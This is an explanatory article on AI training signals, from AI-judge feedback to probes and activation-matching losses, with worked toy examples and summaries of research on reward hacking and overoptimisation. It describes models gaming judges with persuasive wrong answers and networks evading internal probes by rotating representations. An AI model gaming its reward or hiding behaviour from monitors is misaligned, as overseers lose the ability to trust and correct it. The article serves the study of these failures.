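# Training signals ordered by distance from the model: AI feedback, output probabilities and internal states

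## What a training signal is, and how its distance from the model is defined

A training signal is the quantity that determines how a model's weights, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, change during training. A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge corpus, and the signal is the text that came next. Developers also want models to have traits that no corpus supplies, such as honesty or resistance to flattery, so they have to build a signal for those. In the early 2020s this signal usually came from people comparing answers, but now it often comes from another model. It can be that model's assessment of a finished answer, a text to imitate, the output probabilities for a text, or a quantity computed from the vectors inside the network.

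All of these signals are proxy objectives, measurable stand-ins for what the developer wants. Training can raise a model's score on a proxy without producing what the developer wants, which is called gaming or reward hacking. A natural guess is that signals taken closer to the model's own computation are harder to game. Testing this guess requires a definition of "closer", and the easiest way to get one is to follow a single answer from the model's internal computation outward.

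### One answer, from prompt to verdict

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, train models on multiple-choice questions in which the user favours a wrong option. In one example, the user says they like answer A and then asks what 2 + 2 is, where A is 5 and B is 4. A model is sycophantic if it picks B when given only the question but A when the user's opinion is included. They call the question alone the clean prompt and the version with the opinion the wrapped prompt.

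The model splits the wrapped prompt into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each token as a vector. The network's layers then transform these vectors, called activations, one layer at a time. Each layer receives the main set of activations, called the residual stream, adds to it and passes it on. In LLaMA 7B, a small open model, each vector in this stream holds 4,096 numbers, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026). After the last layer, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, then normalises the logits into probabilities.

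Suppose that A and B are the only candidates and that A's logit is one point higher, so A gets a probability of 73% and B gets 27%. On the clean prompt, suppose B gets 95%. These figures are invented, as are the later ones for this question. The system now draws a token at random according to the probabilities and gets A. For a longer answer, it repeats the draw for each token, so the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In this view, the model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

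In the cases covered here, a language model called the judge assesses the response, and its verdict serves as feedback. The text the judge receives, the letter A, doesn't show whether the policy gave that answer a probability of 73% or 99%, or whether the network had represented the correct sum in its middle layers. The judge may return a score, and the developer may fit another model to many such verdicts. A signal's distance from the model is the number of these steps (sampling text, reading it, judging it, summarising the judgement) between the policy's computation and the quantity that trains it.

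### How a signal changes the weights

With a supervised loss, the developer supplies the right answer, called the target, and training makes it more probable. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gives the target. If the target is B and the policy gives it 27%, the loss is 1.31, and at 95% it would be 0.05. An algorithm computes the gradient, which is how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

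Reinforcement learning works without a target. The policy produces several responses, a scorer gives each one a number called a reward, and the update makes the better-scoring responses more likely and the worse ones less likely. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that supervised fine-tuning updates the policy token by token towards a specific text, while preference-based training works on whole responses and can also push the policy away from bad ones. Because the responses come from the policy itself, reinforcement learning can only strengthen those it already produces now and then. The update uses the score, but no gradient passes through the scorer to the policy's weights, so the update has no information about which small change in the scorer's input would have raised the score. A loss that runs through a differentiable scorer provides that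 information.

Since the reward is only a proxy, trainers usually add a KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the penalty charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy, typically a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The objective becomes

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where x is the prompt, y a response sampled from the policy π, r the reward, π_ref the reference policy and β the price of drifting. Lambert derives the exact solution: take the reference probability of each response, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale so that everything sums to one. For the toy question, let B earn a reward of 1 and A a reward of 0. With β = 1 the two options end up at 50% each. With β = 0.1, B gets more than 99.9%.

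If a judge that favors agreeable answers swapped the rewards, the policy would give A a probability of more than 99.9% at β = 0.1. The penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved, so it limits both improvement and gaming.

### Six places to take the signal from

Every method below requires the ability to change the policy's weights. What differs is the access that the signal itself requires.

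The farthest signal comes from reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. The term goes back to Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who in *Constitutional AI* (2022) trained a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. People wrote only a short list of principles, called the constitution. For each prompt, a feedback model received two responses and a principle, and picked the response that fitted the principle better. For the toy question, it might prefer a reply that picks B to one that picks A. Lambert explains that in early versions developers could compare the probabilities the feedback model gave to the two options, whereas now the model more often writes out its reasoning before choosing. These choices train a reward model, which gives any response a single score, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce responses that score higher. The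 reward model is fitted so that the gap between two scores predicts the feedback model's preference. Under the standard Bradley–Terry formula, scores of 1.2 and −0.5 imply that the feedback model prefers the higher-scoring reply about 85% of the time. Only the gap matters, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged.

AI feedback requires only text. Lambert estimates that a piece of human preference data costs a dollar or more, while a piece of AI feedback costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he says human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are less noisy but more biased. Bias is the greater problem for gaming because noise averages out over many examples, while the policy can learn to exploit a consistent bias.

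The judge's score can also serve directly as the reward, which removes the step of summarizing many verdicts in a separate reward model. The judge receives the question and the reply, perhaps with a rubric, and returns a score, such as 2 out of 10 for the reply that picks A. This method also needs only text, so the judge can be a model behind a commercial interface.

The next signal closer to the model is target text, a string for the model to reproduce. For the toy question, it is "B". A person or a stronger model can write it. Constitutional AI appears twice in the ordering because its first phase also used target text, with the model criticising and revising its own answers and then training on the revisions. In consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a prompt with an irrelevant cue as it would without the cue, the target comes from the model itself. Bias-augmented consistency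 training (BCT) samples a response to the clean prompt from the initial weights, then fine-tunes the policy to give that response to the wrapped prompt, which includes the cue. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) writes the loss as −log π(y | x), summed over the wrapped prompts x, with y the sampled response. BCT needs no judge during training, but the developer has to trust the answer to the clean prompt. If the model gets the sum wrong there, BCT trains it to repeat the error on the wrapped prompt.

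A sampled "B" doesn't show how probable B was. With target output probabilities, the signal becomes "B 95%, A 5%", and the policy learns to reproduce the whole distribution. This is knowledge distillation in its original sense, where a teacher model supplies the probabilities. In the on-policy variant, the policy writes the response and the teacher scores each token by log π_teacher − log π. If the teacher is a frozen copy of the model that is shown the clean prompt, a sampled A scores −2.68 and a sampled B scores +1.26. Distillation of this kind requires access to the teacher's probabilities, not just its text. The teacher and the policy also usually need the same tokenizer, the scheme that splits text into tokens. According to Lambert in *Lecture 7* of his post-training course, this is partly why the technique does well within a single developer's family of models.

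The last two signals come from inside a network. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and estimates some property, such as whether a claim is false. For the toy question, a sycophancy probe might output a 90% chance that the reply merely defers to the user, and training would use that number as a penalty. The signal also depends on whoever or whatever labels the examples the probe learns from. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a project of the interpretability company Goodfire, built probes to reward the correction of false claims. Their labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web when labelling factual claims. The probes imitate an AI judge at about a ninetieth of the cost, so the signal still depends on a judge, but indirectly, through the labels.

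Nearest of all is a loss on the activations themselves. Irpan and colleagues introduced activation consistency training, or ACT. They run the initial model on the clean prompt, store its residual stream, and train the policy so that its residual stream on the wrapped prompt comes out the same. The loss is the squared distance between the two sets of vectors, averaged over layers and over the tokens that the prompts share at the end:

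average of ‖ h(wrapped) − h_initial(clean) ‖²

For the toy question, those shared tokens are the sum and its two options. The signal is thousands of target numbers per token and layer, fixed before the policy has written any reply. None of them refers to B. The developer needs the full weights at every layer, and training can be unstable. It diverged when Irpan and colleagues matched all token positions. Besides the residual stream, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, also match attention weights, which govern how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the states inside each layer's feed-forward blocks. They treat where to set the target and how to measure disagreement as separate design choices.

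### What the ordering mixes together

Counting the steps gives a clear order only for the signals farthest from the model. A loss on output probabilities and a loss on activations tie, because neither involves reading or judging, so they are ordered by depth in the network. A probe is harder to place because it takes its input from inside a network but then classifies it and summarises the result in one number, as a judge does. In the Goodfire set-up, the policy writes its text first, and the probe then runs on the activations of the base model as it processes that text, so the policy's own activations play no part in the reward.

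A reward model is almost a probe. Liu and colleagues give its standard form as a weighted sum over a hidden state of a language model, and a commenter on Neel Nanda's essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) made the same observation. Methods in the first and fifth places of the ordering can therefore use the same arithmetic and differ in which layer they use and how they were trained. The ordering is a convenient way to arrange methods, but it is not an established scale and has no unit.

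It also combines where the signal is read with two other properties. One is whether training maximises a score or matches a target. Matching has a natural stopping point, because the loss reaches its minimum when the policy and target agree. Maximising a score rewards every further increase, even in regions where the scorer had no training examples. The training algorithm does not determine which of the two applies. For example, developers often run on-policy distillation as reinforcement learning, but it counts as matching because the signal vanishes once the student and teacher agree.

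The other property is whether the scorer is frozen, which can mean two things. A developer can freeze only the probe's weights and still have it read the policy's activations, which change with every update. Or the developer can also freeze the network the probe reads from, as Prasad and colleagues do.

| Method | Where the signal is read | Maximised or matched | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
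| RLAIF with a reward model | finished text | maximised | reward model |
| Judge's direct score | finished text | maximised | judge |
| BCT | text sampled on the clean prompt | matched | target text |
| On-policy distillation | output probabilities | matched | teacher |
| Probe as reward (Prasad and colleagues) | base model's activations on the policy's text | maximised | probe and base model |
| Probe inside the loss | policy's own activations | maximised | probe at most |
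| ACT | policy's own residual stream | matched | target activations |

A judge's score and ACT therefore differ in both where the signal is read and what kind of objective it serves. If ACT proves harder to game, the reason may be mainly its matching objective rather than its use of activations. The two probe rows also differ in more than one way. The forum essay *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026), which argues for training on internal signals, expects a probe inside the loss to fail quickly, because gradient descent can easily evade it by slightly rotating a representation. In the discussion below the essay, its author ranks that arrangement last, a probe used only as a reward second, and a probe on a frozen model first. This ranking is an opinion about mechanisms, and it runs opposite to distance, since the arrangement with the most direct contact with the policy's activations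 comes last.

### The hypothesis, and what would count against it

The claim under test is that, other things being equal, a signal taken closer to the model's computation is harder to game. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* argues that rewarding outputs produces outputs that score well but doesn't guarantee anything about the process that produced them. For example, a model asked to add two and two may choose the correct option, B, because it did the addition or because it learned to contradict users who offer an opinion. A loss that trains the residual stream to match its state on the clean prompt, which leaves out the user's opinion, constrains that process more tightly.

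The same essay quotes and accepts an opposing warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky that training against a detector of bad thoughts favours both better thoughts and bad thoughts that the detector misses. Steven Byrnes, in his essay *in highly contingent defense of interpretability in the loop* (2026), calls this argument entirely right for the ordinary case, but makes an exception for designs in which the reward cannot directly alter the representations that the detector reads. If Yudkowsky and Byrnes are right, moving the signal inwards changes what gets gamed but may not reduce the amount of gaming.

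Gaming shows up as a gap between the training signal and a measurement not used in training, such as how often the model in the sycophancy example picks the user's wrong answer on new questions. The hypothesis fails if, under similar optimisation pressure, a near signal produces as wide a gap as a far one. This would happen if the probe no longer fired, or the activations matched, but the model still chose A. The hypothesis also fails if near signals lose their advantage once experimenters hold the other two properties fixed. A near signal can work less well without being gamed, as when ACT leaves some sycophancy in place and its loss stays high.

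Independent checks are harder to find when the training signal is closer to the model. A developer who trains on text can still use the activations as an independent check, as one critic argues in the comments on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. A developer who has trained on the activations has fewer checks left. They can test the model's behaviour on new questions, use a different kind of detector, or train a new probe afterwards, though Nanda says he does not know whether a new probe would still work.

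## What theory predicts about gaming at each distance

If training optimises a signal perfectly, a short calculation gives the policy that comes out at the end. It is easiest to do for a judge. Write the score s that a judge gives to a response y as

s(y) = v(y) + e(y)

where v is the response's true value to the developer and e is the judge's systematic error, which is the same every time it scores that response. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between true and proxy reward the proxy gap. They argue that replacing human labellers with an AI judge moves this gap and does not close it, because the reward inherits the judge's blind spots.

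### Where training against a judge ends up

For a single prompt, the trainer wants the policy π that maximises the expected score minus β times the divergence from the reference policy. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, finds it by setting the derivative with respect to each probability π(y) to zero:

s(y) − β · ( log[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] + 1 ) − λ = 0

The constant λ enforces the condition that the probabilities sum to one, and it is the same for every response. Solving for π(y) gives

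π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( s(y)/β ) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The objective is strictly concave, so this maximum is the only one. It is the formula from Lambert's textbook, and substituting v + e for s shows what goes wrong:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( v(y)/β ) · exp( e(y)/β )

Lowering β increases the policy's weight on value and on the judge's error by the same factor. Only differences in error between responses affect the policy, because an error that is equal for all responses cancels when we divide by Z.

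In an invented example, a model can answer a question in three ways. The correct answer has a reference probability of 0.70, and the judge scores it 0.8. A plain wrong answer has a reference probability of 0.28 and a score of 0.2. A persuasive wrong answer has a reference probability of only 0.02, but the judge scores it 1.0. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the judge's errors are −0.2, +0.2 and +1.0.

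| Policy | Correct | Plain wrong | Persuasive wrong | Expected score | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70% | 28% | 2% | 0.64 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 79.7% | 17.5% | 2.8% | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| β = 0.2 | 91.1% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| β = 0.05 | 39.1% | under 0.1% | 60.9% | 0.92 | 1.85 |

As β falls, the judge at first helps a lot, because most of the probability lost by the plain wrong answer goes to the correct one. Accuracy peaks at 91% near β = 0.21. By then the plain wrong answer has almost no probability left to lose, so any further rise in the score has to come from the persuasive wrong answer. Below about β = 0.07, the policy is less accurate than before training, while its expected score keeps rising towards 1.

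With no penalty, the policy would give the persuasive wrong answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximising reward alone always collapses the policy onto the highest-scoring text. They consider this a defect even when the reward is perfect, because the model's outputs lose their variety.

The protection the penalty offers depends on how large the rare errors can get. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model and being no more useful. Suppose some text scores 10,000 and the reference model produces it once in a million responses. A policy that produces it once in a thousand adds about 10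 to its average score, and its divergence from the reference is only about 0.006. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty enough makes the policy arbitrarily useful.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) likewise find that whether over-optimisation is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the error distribution.

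Kwa and colleagues sampled the scores of two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would diverge by about 13 units and gain less than 0.03 in reward. Bounded scores, such as those from a judge who marks out of ten, rule out the catastrophic case altogether. But a policy can still end up worse than it started, as in the toy example, where scores never exceed 1. The favourable theorem assumes that error and value are independent, so it doesn't cover the example, where the biggest error falls on a wrong answer. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence seems to fail in practice too.

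### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be a policy's expected true reward and J₂(π) its expected proxy reward. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The toy judge qualifies because lowering β from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the expected score from 0.80 to 0.92 but cuts accuracy from 91% to 39%.

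Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is safe, since the robot never scores higher by cleaning fewer rooms. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though it is worth half as much. So leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless, but it's hard to tell when.

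Their main theorem is much more pessimistic. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Unless two such sums rank all policies identically or one of them is constant, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. So if the set of policies includes small changes in every direction, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks all policies the same way the true reward does.

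The theorem doesn't imply that training will find the bad policy, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. The definition also counts policies that do well on the true reward and badly on the proxy, which training on the proxy would seldom reach. The theorem covers sets of policies with room to vary in every direction, whereas a neural network with a fixed number of weights can represent only a small part of all distributions over long texts. For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable proxies always exist.

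A definition that nearly every proxy fails has limited use for comparing signals. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and calls it hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes this condition as J_true(π*_proxy) < J_true(π_ref) and notes that it is less strict than the 2022 definition.

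The toy judge also fails this test. Under the reference policy, its scores have a correlation of 0.92 with correctness, so a developer who validated it on ordinary outputs would have seen no reason to worry. Under the policy trained at β = 0.05, the correlation is almost exactly −1, because nearly all the remaining answers are either correct with a score of 0.8 or wrong with a score of 1.0.

### What changes with a target to match

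Now replace the judge with a teacher that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.85 and everything else 0.15. If the policy gives the correct answer a probability p, the KL loss is

0.85 · log( 0.85 / p ) + 0.15 · log( 0.15 / (1 − p) )

This is 0.061 at p = 0.70, zero at p = 0.85 and 0.070 at p = 0.95. Above p = 0.85, the gradient changes sign and pushes the policy back toward 0.85, however long training runs.

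Given enough samples, training on text sampled from the teacher has the same minimum. Fan shows that the expected loss on such text equals this divergence plus the teacher's entropy (a measure of how spread out its answers are), which doesn't depend on the policy's weights. With only one sampled answer to one prompt, though, the loss keeps falling until the policy gives that answer a probability of 1.

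On-policy distillation swaps the two distributions and minimises KL(π ‖ π_T), the reverse KL, where π_T is the teacher. This loss also reaches zero only at p = 0.85. Multiplying it by −1 and writing out the logarithm gives

−KL( π ‖ π_T ) = E[ log π_T(y) ] + H(π)

where the expectation is over the policy's own responses and H is the policy's entropy. The right-hand side is a reward, the teacher's log-probability, plus a bonus for keeping answers varied. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) accordingly treats this kind of distillation as policy optimisation with a reward that comes from the teacher. Without the entropy term, the best policy gives the teacher's favourite answer every time. Here that means perfect accuracy, but on a question where the teacher leans the wrong way, the policy would always be wrong. The teacher and its distance from the policy are the same in both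 cases, and a single term decides whether the objective has a stopping point.

The weight on the reward also matters. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) shows that on-policy distillation is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty in which reward and penalty always have equal weight. The reward is log(π_T/π_ref), which measures how much more the teacher favours an answer than a reference model does. The paper proposes increasing the reward's weight. If the reference gives the right answer a probability of 0.70 and the teacher gives it 0.85, doubling the weight moves the optimum to 0.93, beyond the teacher. If the teacher had instead drifted from the reference towards a wrong answer, doubling the weight would make the optimum favour that answer even more than the teacher does.

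The translation also runs the other way. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out the algebra line by line for the objective used with a judge:

E[ s(y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = β · log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

Since log Z doesn't depend on the policy, maximising the penalised score is the same as matching π*, the optimum derived above. Korbak and colleagues attribute the method's success to divergence minimisation rather than reward maximisation.

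Reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty therefore has a stopping point. The judge's scores and β determine that point without anyone choosing it, and the developer sees the resulting behavior only after training. With distillation, the developer can test the teacher before training the student. But a teacher can also have a reward built into it. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) builds such a teacher by exponentially tilting the student's base model, using the contrast between two other models. If a developer built a teacher by tilting the toy model with the toy judge at β = 0.05, a student that matched it perfectly would be right 39% of the time.

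The loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly, including its errors. A student that started at 0.95 would therefore get steadily worse as it learned from the 0.85 teacher, even as its loss fell. Under a strict reading of the 2022 definition, this makes the teacher a hackable proxy too, but the student's decline would stop at 0.85.

The inherited errors may not be visible in the training data. *Imprinting* (2026) argues that distillation can shift a student's behaviour. It collects answers to science and reasoning questions from teachers modified to accept or avoid harm, and keeps only correct answers to the same questions from each teacher. The data therefore contain no harmful requests or refusals, and checking the answers for correctness can't remove whatever a student picks up from them.

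A student that matches its teacher perfectly can't surpass it, but real students are imperfect copies, and the imperfections sometimes help. *Proximal Policy Distillation* (2024) trained game-playing agents on deliberately corrupted teachers. On four Atari games, the corrupted teachers scored 0.42 times the original teachers' level, while students trained by two standard methods reached 0.48 and 0.52. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so this is weak evidence for a small effect.

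A more serious gap in the theory concerns which text the loss is computed on. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores each token given what the student has already written, so the student's earlier tokens affect the teacher's later scores. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) reports that the share of repetitive responses to a fixed set of prompts rose from 16.8% to 48% over training. Once a text has repeated itself often enough, the teacher also assigns a high probability to more repetition, so its predictions are close to the student's. In a controlled test, sixteen repetitions reduced the divergence between the two models by a factor of 63.

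An exact match at every token would prevent this, because the student would have to begin its answers as the teacher does and would seldom enter a loop. But real training never gets the loss to zero, and a student that can't match the teacher on hard text can still lower its loss by writing easy text. The paper offers this explanation as a conjecture. If it is right, a student can game a matched target even when the target is near the model's computation, by choosing the context.

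### What internal targets leave open

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector h, usually followed by a function that turns the sum into a probability:

reading = σ( w · h + b )

If h has 4,096 dimensions, as in LLaMA 7B, the reading depends only on its component along w. Moving h in any of the 4,095 directions at right angles to w leaves the reading unchanged. The slightly rotated representations that the forum essay warns about are an example. If the network represents deference to the user by a vector of length a at an angle θ to w, that vector contributes a · cos θ to the reading. Turning it until it is at right angles to w reduces its contribution to zero without changing its length. Later layers would have to adapt to keep using it, but training adjusts them at the same time. A hundred independent probes would still leave 3,996 directions free.

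Wang and colleagues describe the same problem for any evaluator that compresses a rich set of properties into a score. Many different behaviours then get the same score, so a valid proof may score no higher than a fabricated argument. As Skalse and colleagues recount, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved in 2020 that optimising a proxy which depends on only some of the relevant features can make the true reward arbitrarily low. Their proof assumes that each feature has diminishing returns and that increasing it further means giving up more and more of the others.

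Ordering training signals by how many numbers they supply gives a different result from ordering them by their steps from the model. A judge supplies one number for a whole response. A probe is much closer to the model but also supplies only one number, per response or per token. At each position, target text fixes one token, while target probabilities fix a number for every token in the vocabulary, which often exceeds 50,000. An activation loss fixes thousands of numbers per token at every layer. By this measure, a probe is similar to a judge, and its closeness to the model's computation gives it very little advantage.

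An activation loss constrains far more, but only where it is applied. If ACT matches the last 20 tokens of a prompt in a network with 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional activations, it has about 2.6 million target numbers. If the match is exact at the final layer, the first token of the reply has the same probabilities as on the clean prompt, because the network computes them from the last matched vector. A one-letter answer consists only of that token, so the probabilities of the whole answer match.

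In a longer reply, later tokens can still draw on the user's stated opinion through attention, because the tokens that state it have no counterpart in the clean prompt and the loss doesn't apply to them. The match is also inexact in practice. The loss is an average over 640 vectors (20 tokens at 32 layers), so a mismatch in just one of them barely raises it, even if the answer depends on that vector.

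Training will exploit the free dimensions only if something pushes the network into them. When a probe is used as a penalty, another part of the training objective may reward the behaviour that the probe penalises, and the network can then satisfy both by producing the behaviour in a form the probe doesn't detect. Training a network only to match its own clean-prompt activations creates no such pressure.

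### Goodhart's law at each distance

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest type and the hardest to avoid. If a measure equals the goal plus random noise, selecting for high values of the measure also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The players will be better than average, but not as good as you would expect from their height. The same problem affects every imperfect signal that training maximises, whether it comes from a judge or a probe. It reduces the gain from optimisation but doesn't make performance on the goal worse. Training a student to match a target avoids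 this form of the problem because it doesn't select for high values, although the student still learns noise from the target.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant say this can happen because the measure oversimplifies the relationship or because the relationship itself changes. The toy judge is an example, since its correlation went from 0.92 to −1. Probes face the same danger as judges because developers fit them to activations recorded before training, which will then change those activations. Matching doesn't reward a policy for leaving the target's range, but the repetitive students in *Mismatch Matters* show how a policy can drift out of that range anyway and pull the teacher out too.

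Causal Goodhart occurs when training rewards a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as its example. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. The extreme case is direct manipulation of the measure, as when a schoolteacher changes students' grades.

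A training signal closer to the model can be harder or easier to game. A judge's score depends on the finished answer, so raising it need not improve the process that produced the answer. Activations help produce the answer, which is a real argument for matching them. But a probe finds a direction that correlates with a property, and later layers may not use that direction. A loss that runs through the probe can then change the probe's reading without changing the model's behaviour.

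Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that has its own goals and takes the measure into account. According to the 2022 scaling study, its models were probably too weak to do this, and its results might not extrapolate to models that could. A judge is clearly vulnerable, because the policy controls the text it reads. A reading of internal states is less vulnerable to the extent that the model can't deliberately control those states, but the formal results don't guarantee that it can't.

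### Why a developer might still prefer a judge

Developers have good reasons to use distant signals, even though all the arguments so far count against them. The most important is that judging an answer can be easier than producing it. For example, checking a proof usually takes less skill than finding it.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a paper submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, examines why training a policy through a reward model works better in practice than training it directly on preference data. The reward model can't contain more information than the data it was fitted to, and sampling new responses from the policy adds none. The paper proves that, under idealised assumptions, the two methods give the same result if the policies and the reward models can express the same things. But on a summarisation task with a model of 1.4 billion parameters, direct training beat human-written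 summaries 49.7% of the time, and 52.2% with twice as many passes over the data. The same training loss applied to fresh samples ranked by a reward model reached 56.1%, although both methods used the same human preferences.

The paper tests several explanations and finds most support for the idea that a good judge is a simpler function than a good writer. Under this explanation, the judge takes less data to learn, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple judge. The evidence is weakened by the use of GPT-4o to decide which summaries were better, because some of the measured gain could come from gaming its judgments.

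A judge can also reward qualities that no one has demonstrated. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) points out that imitation optimises whole-response qualities such as helpfulness only indirectly, so it needs enough examples of them. A reward can target these qualities directly, even if it isn't differentiable. In the toy example, training with the judge raises accuracy to 91% at β = 0.2, while a student that matched its teacher would reach only 85%.

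Training still can't bring out a response that the reference model would never give. It can make a rare response more likely, but the change in odds depends on the scores, whether or not the response is correct. At β = 0.05, training multiplies the odds of the persuasive wrong answer against the ordinary correct one by about 55, and it would raise the odds of an equally rare, brilliant solution with the same score by the same factor.

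The case for a judge depends on whether the developer can tell improvement from gaming during training. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, observe that engineers commonly assume, without proof, that a rising reward means a better model. Reward models at the time agreed with only 60–75% of held-out human preferences. In the toy example, the expected score rises at every step, from 0.64 to 0.92, so it doesn't show when accuracy starts to fall. To find that point, the developer needs some correct answers chosen without the judge.

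## Experiments that use an AI judge as the reward

Researchers need a second measure of quality, not used in training, to find out when training against a judge stops helping. This can be a better judge, a group of people or, in mathematics, the correct answers. Experiments with such a measure have found the same pattern in real models as in the toy example. True quality rises at first and then falls, while the training judge's score keeps rising.

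### The rise and fall of true quality

The first careful measurements of overoptimisation date from 2022. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, three OpenAI researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers, because collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive. They treated the gold model's scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of these labels to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

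They did this with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses, the proxy picks the one with the highest score, and no weights change. The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two short formulas fit the curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β · log d)

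Roughly, α describes how much moving away from the starting model helps at first, and β describes how quickly exploitation of the proxy reduces the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its derivative is zero. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully at n = 60,000.

Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered little, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of gold score against divergence, though the team warns that this result may depend on the training settings.

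The fall in the gold score also rules out regressional Goodhart as a full explanation, because well-behaved random noise would have slowed the score's rise but not reversed it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference labels, without a reward model. It makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely, relative to a reference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the results with human summaries.

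Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in quality. With a weak penalty for leaving the reference model, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well. A length penalty didn't fix the problem, and a DPO model's accuracy at ranking preference pairs was almost unrelated to the quality of its summaries. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the labels don't cover most possible responses, so training can shift probability to text that no one has compared. Removing the reward model connects the labels more directly to the policy, but it didn't prevent over-optimisation here.

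### Direct scores and fresh feedback

People supplied the labels in those summarisation experiments. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI judge could replace them, using Google's PaLM 2 models and human evaluators. The evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI feedback to those from the supervised starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human feedback. In helpful dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%. The evaluators had no significant preference between the two trained policies on either task. On prompts that invited harmful replies, they rated 88% of responses harmless after training on AI feedback, 76% after training on human feedback and 64% for the supervised model.

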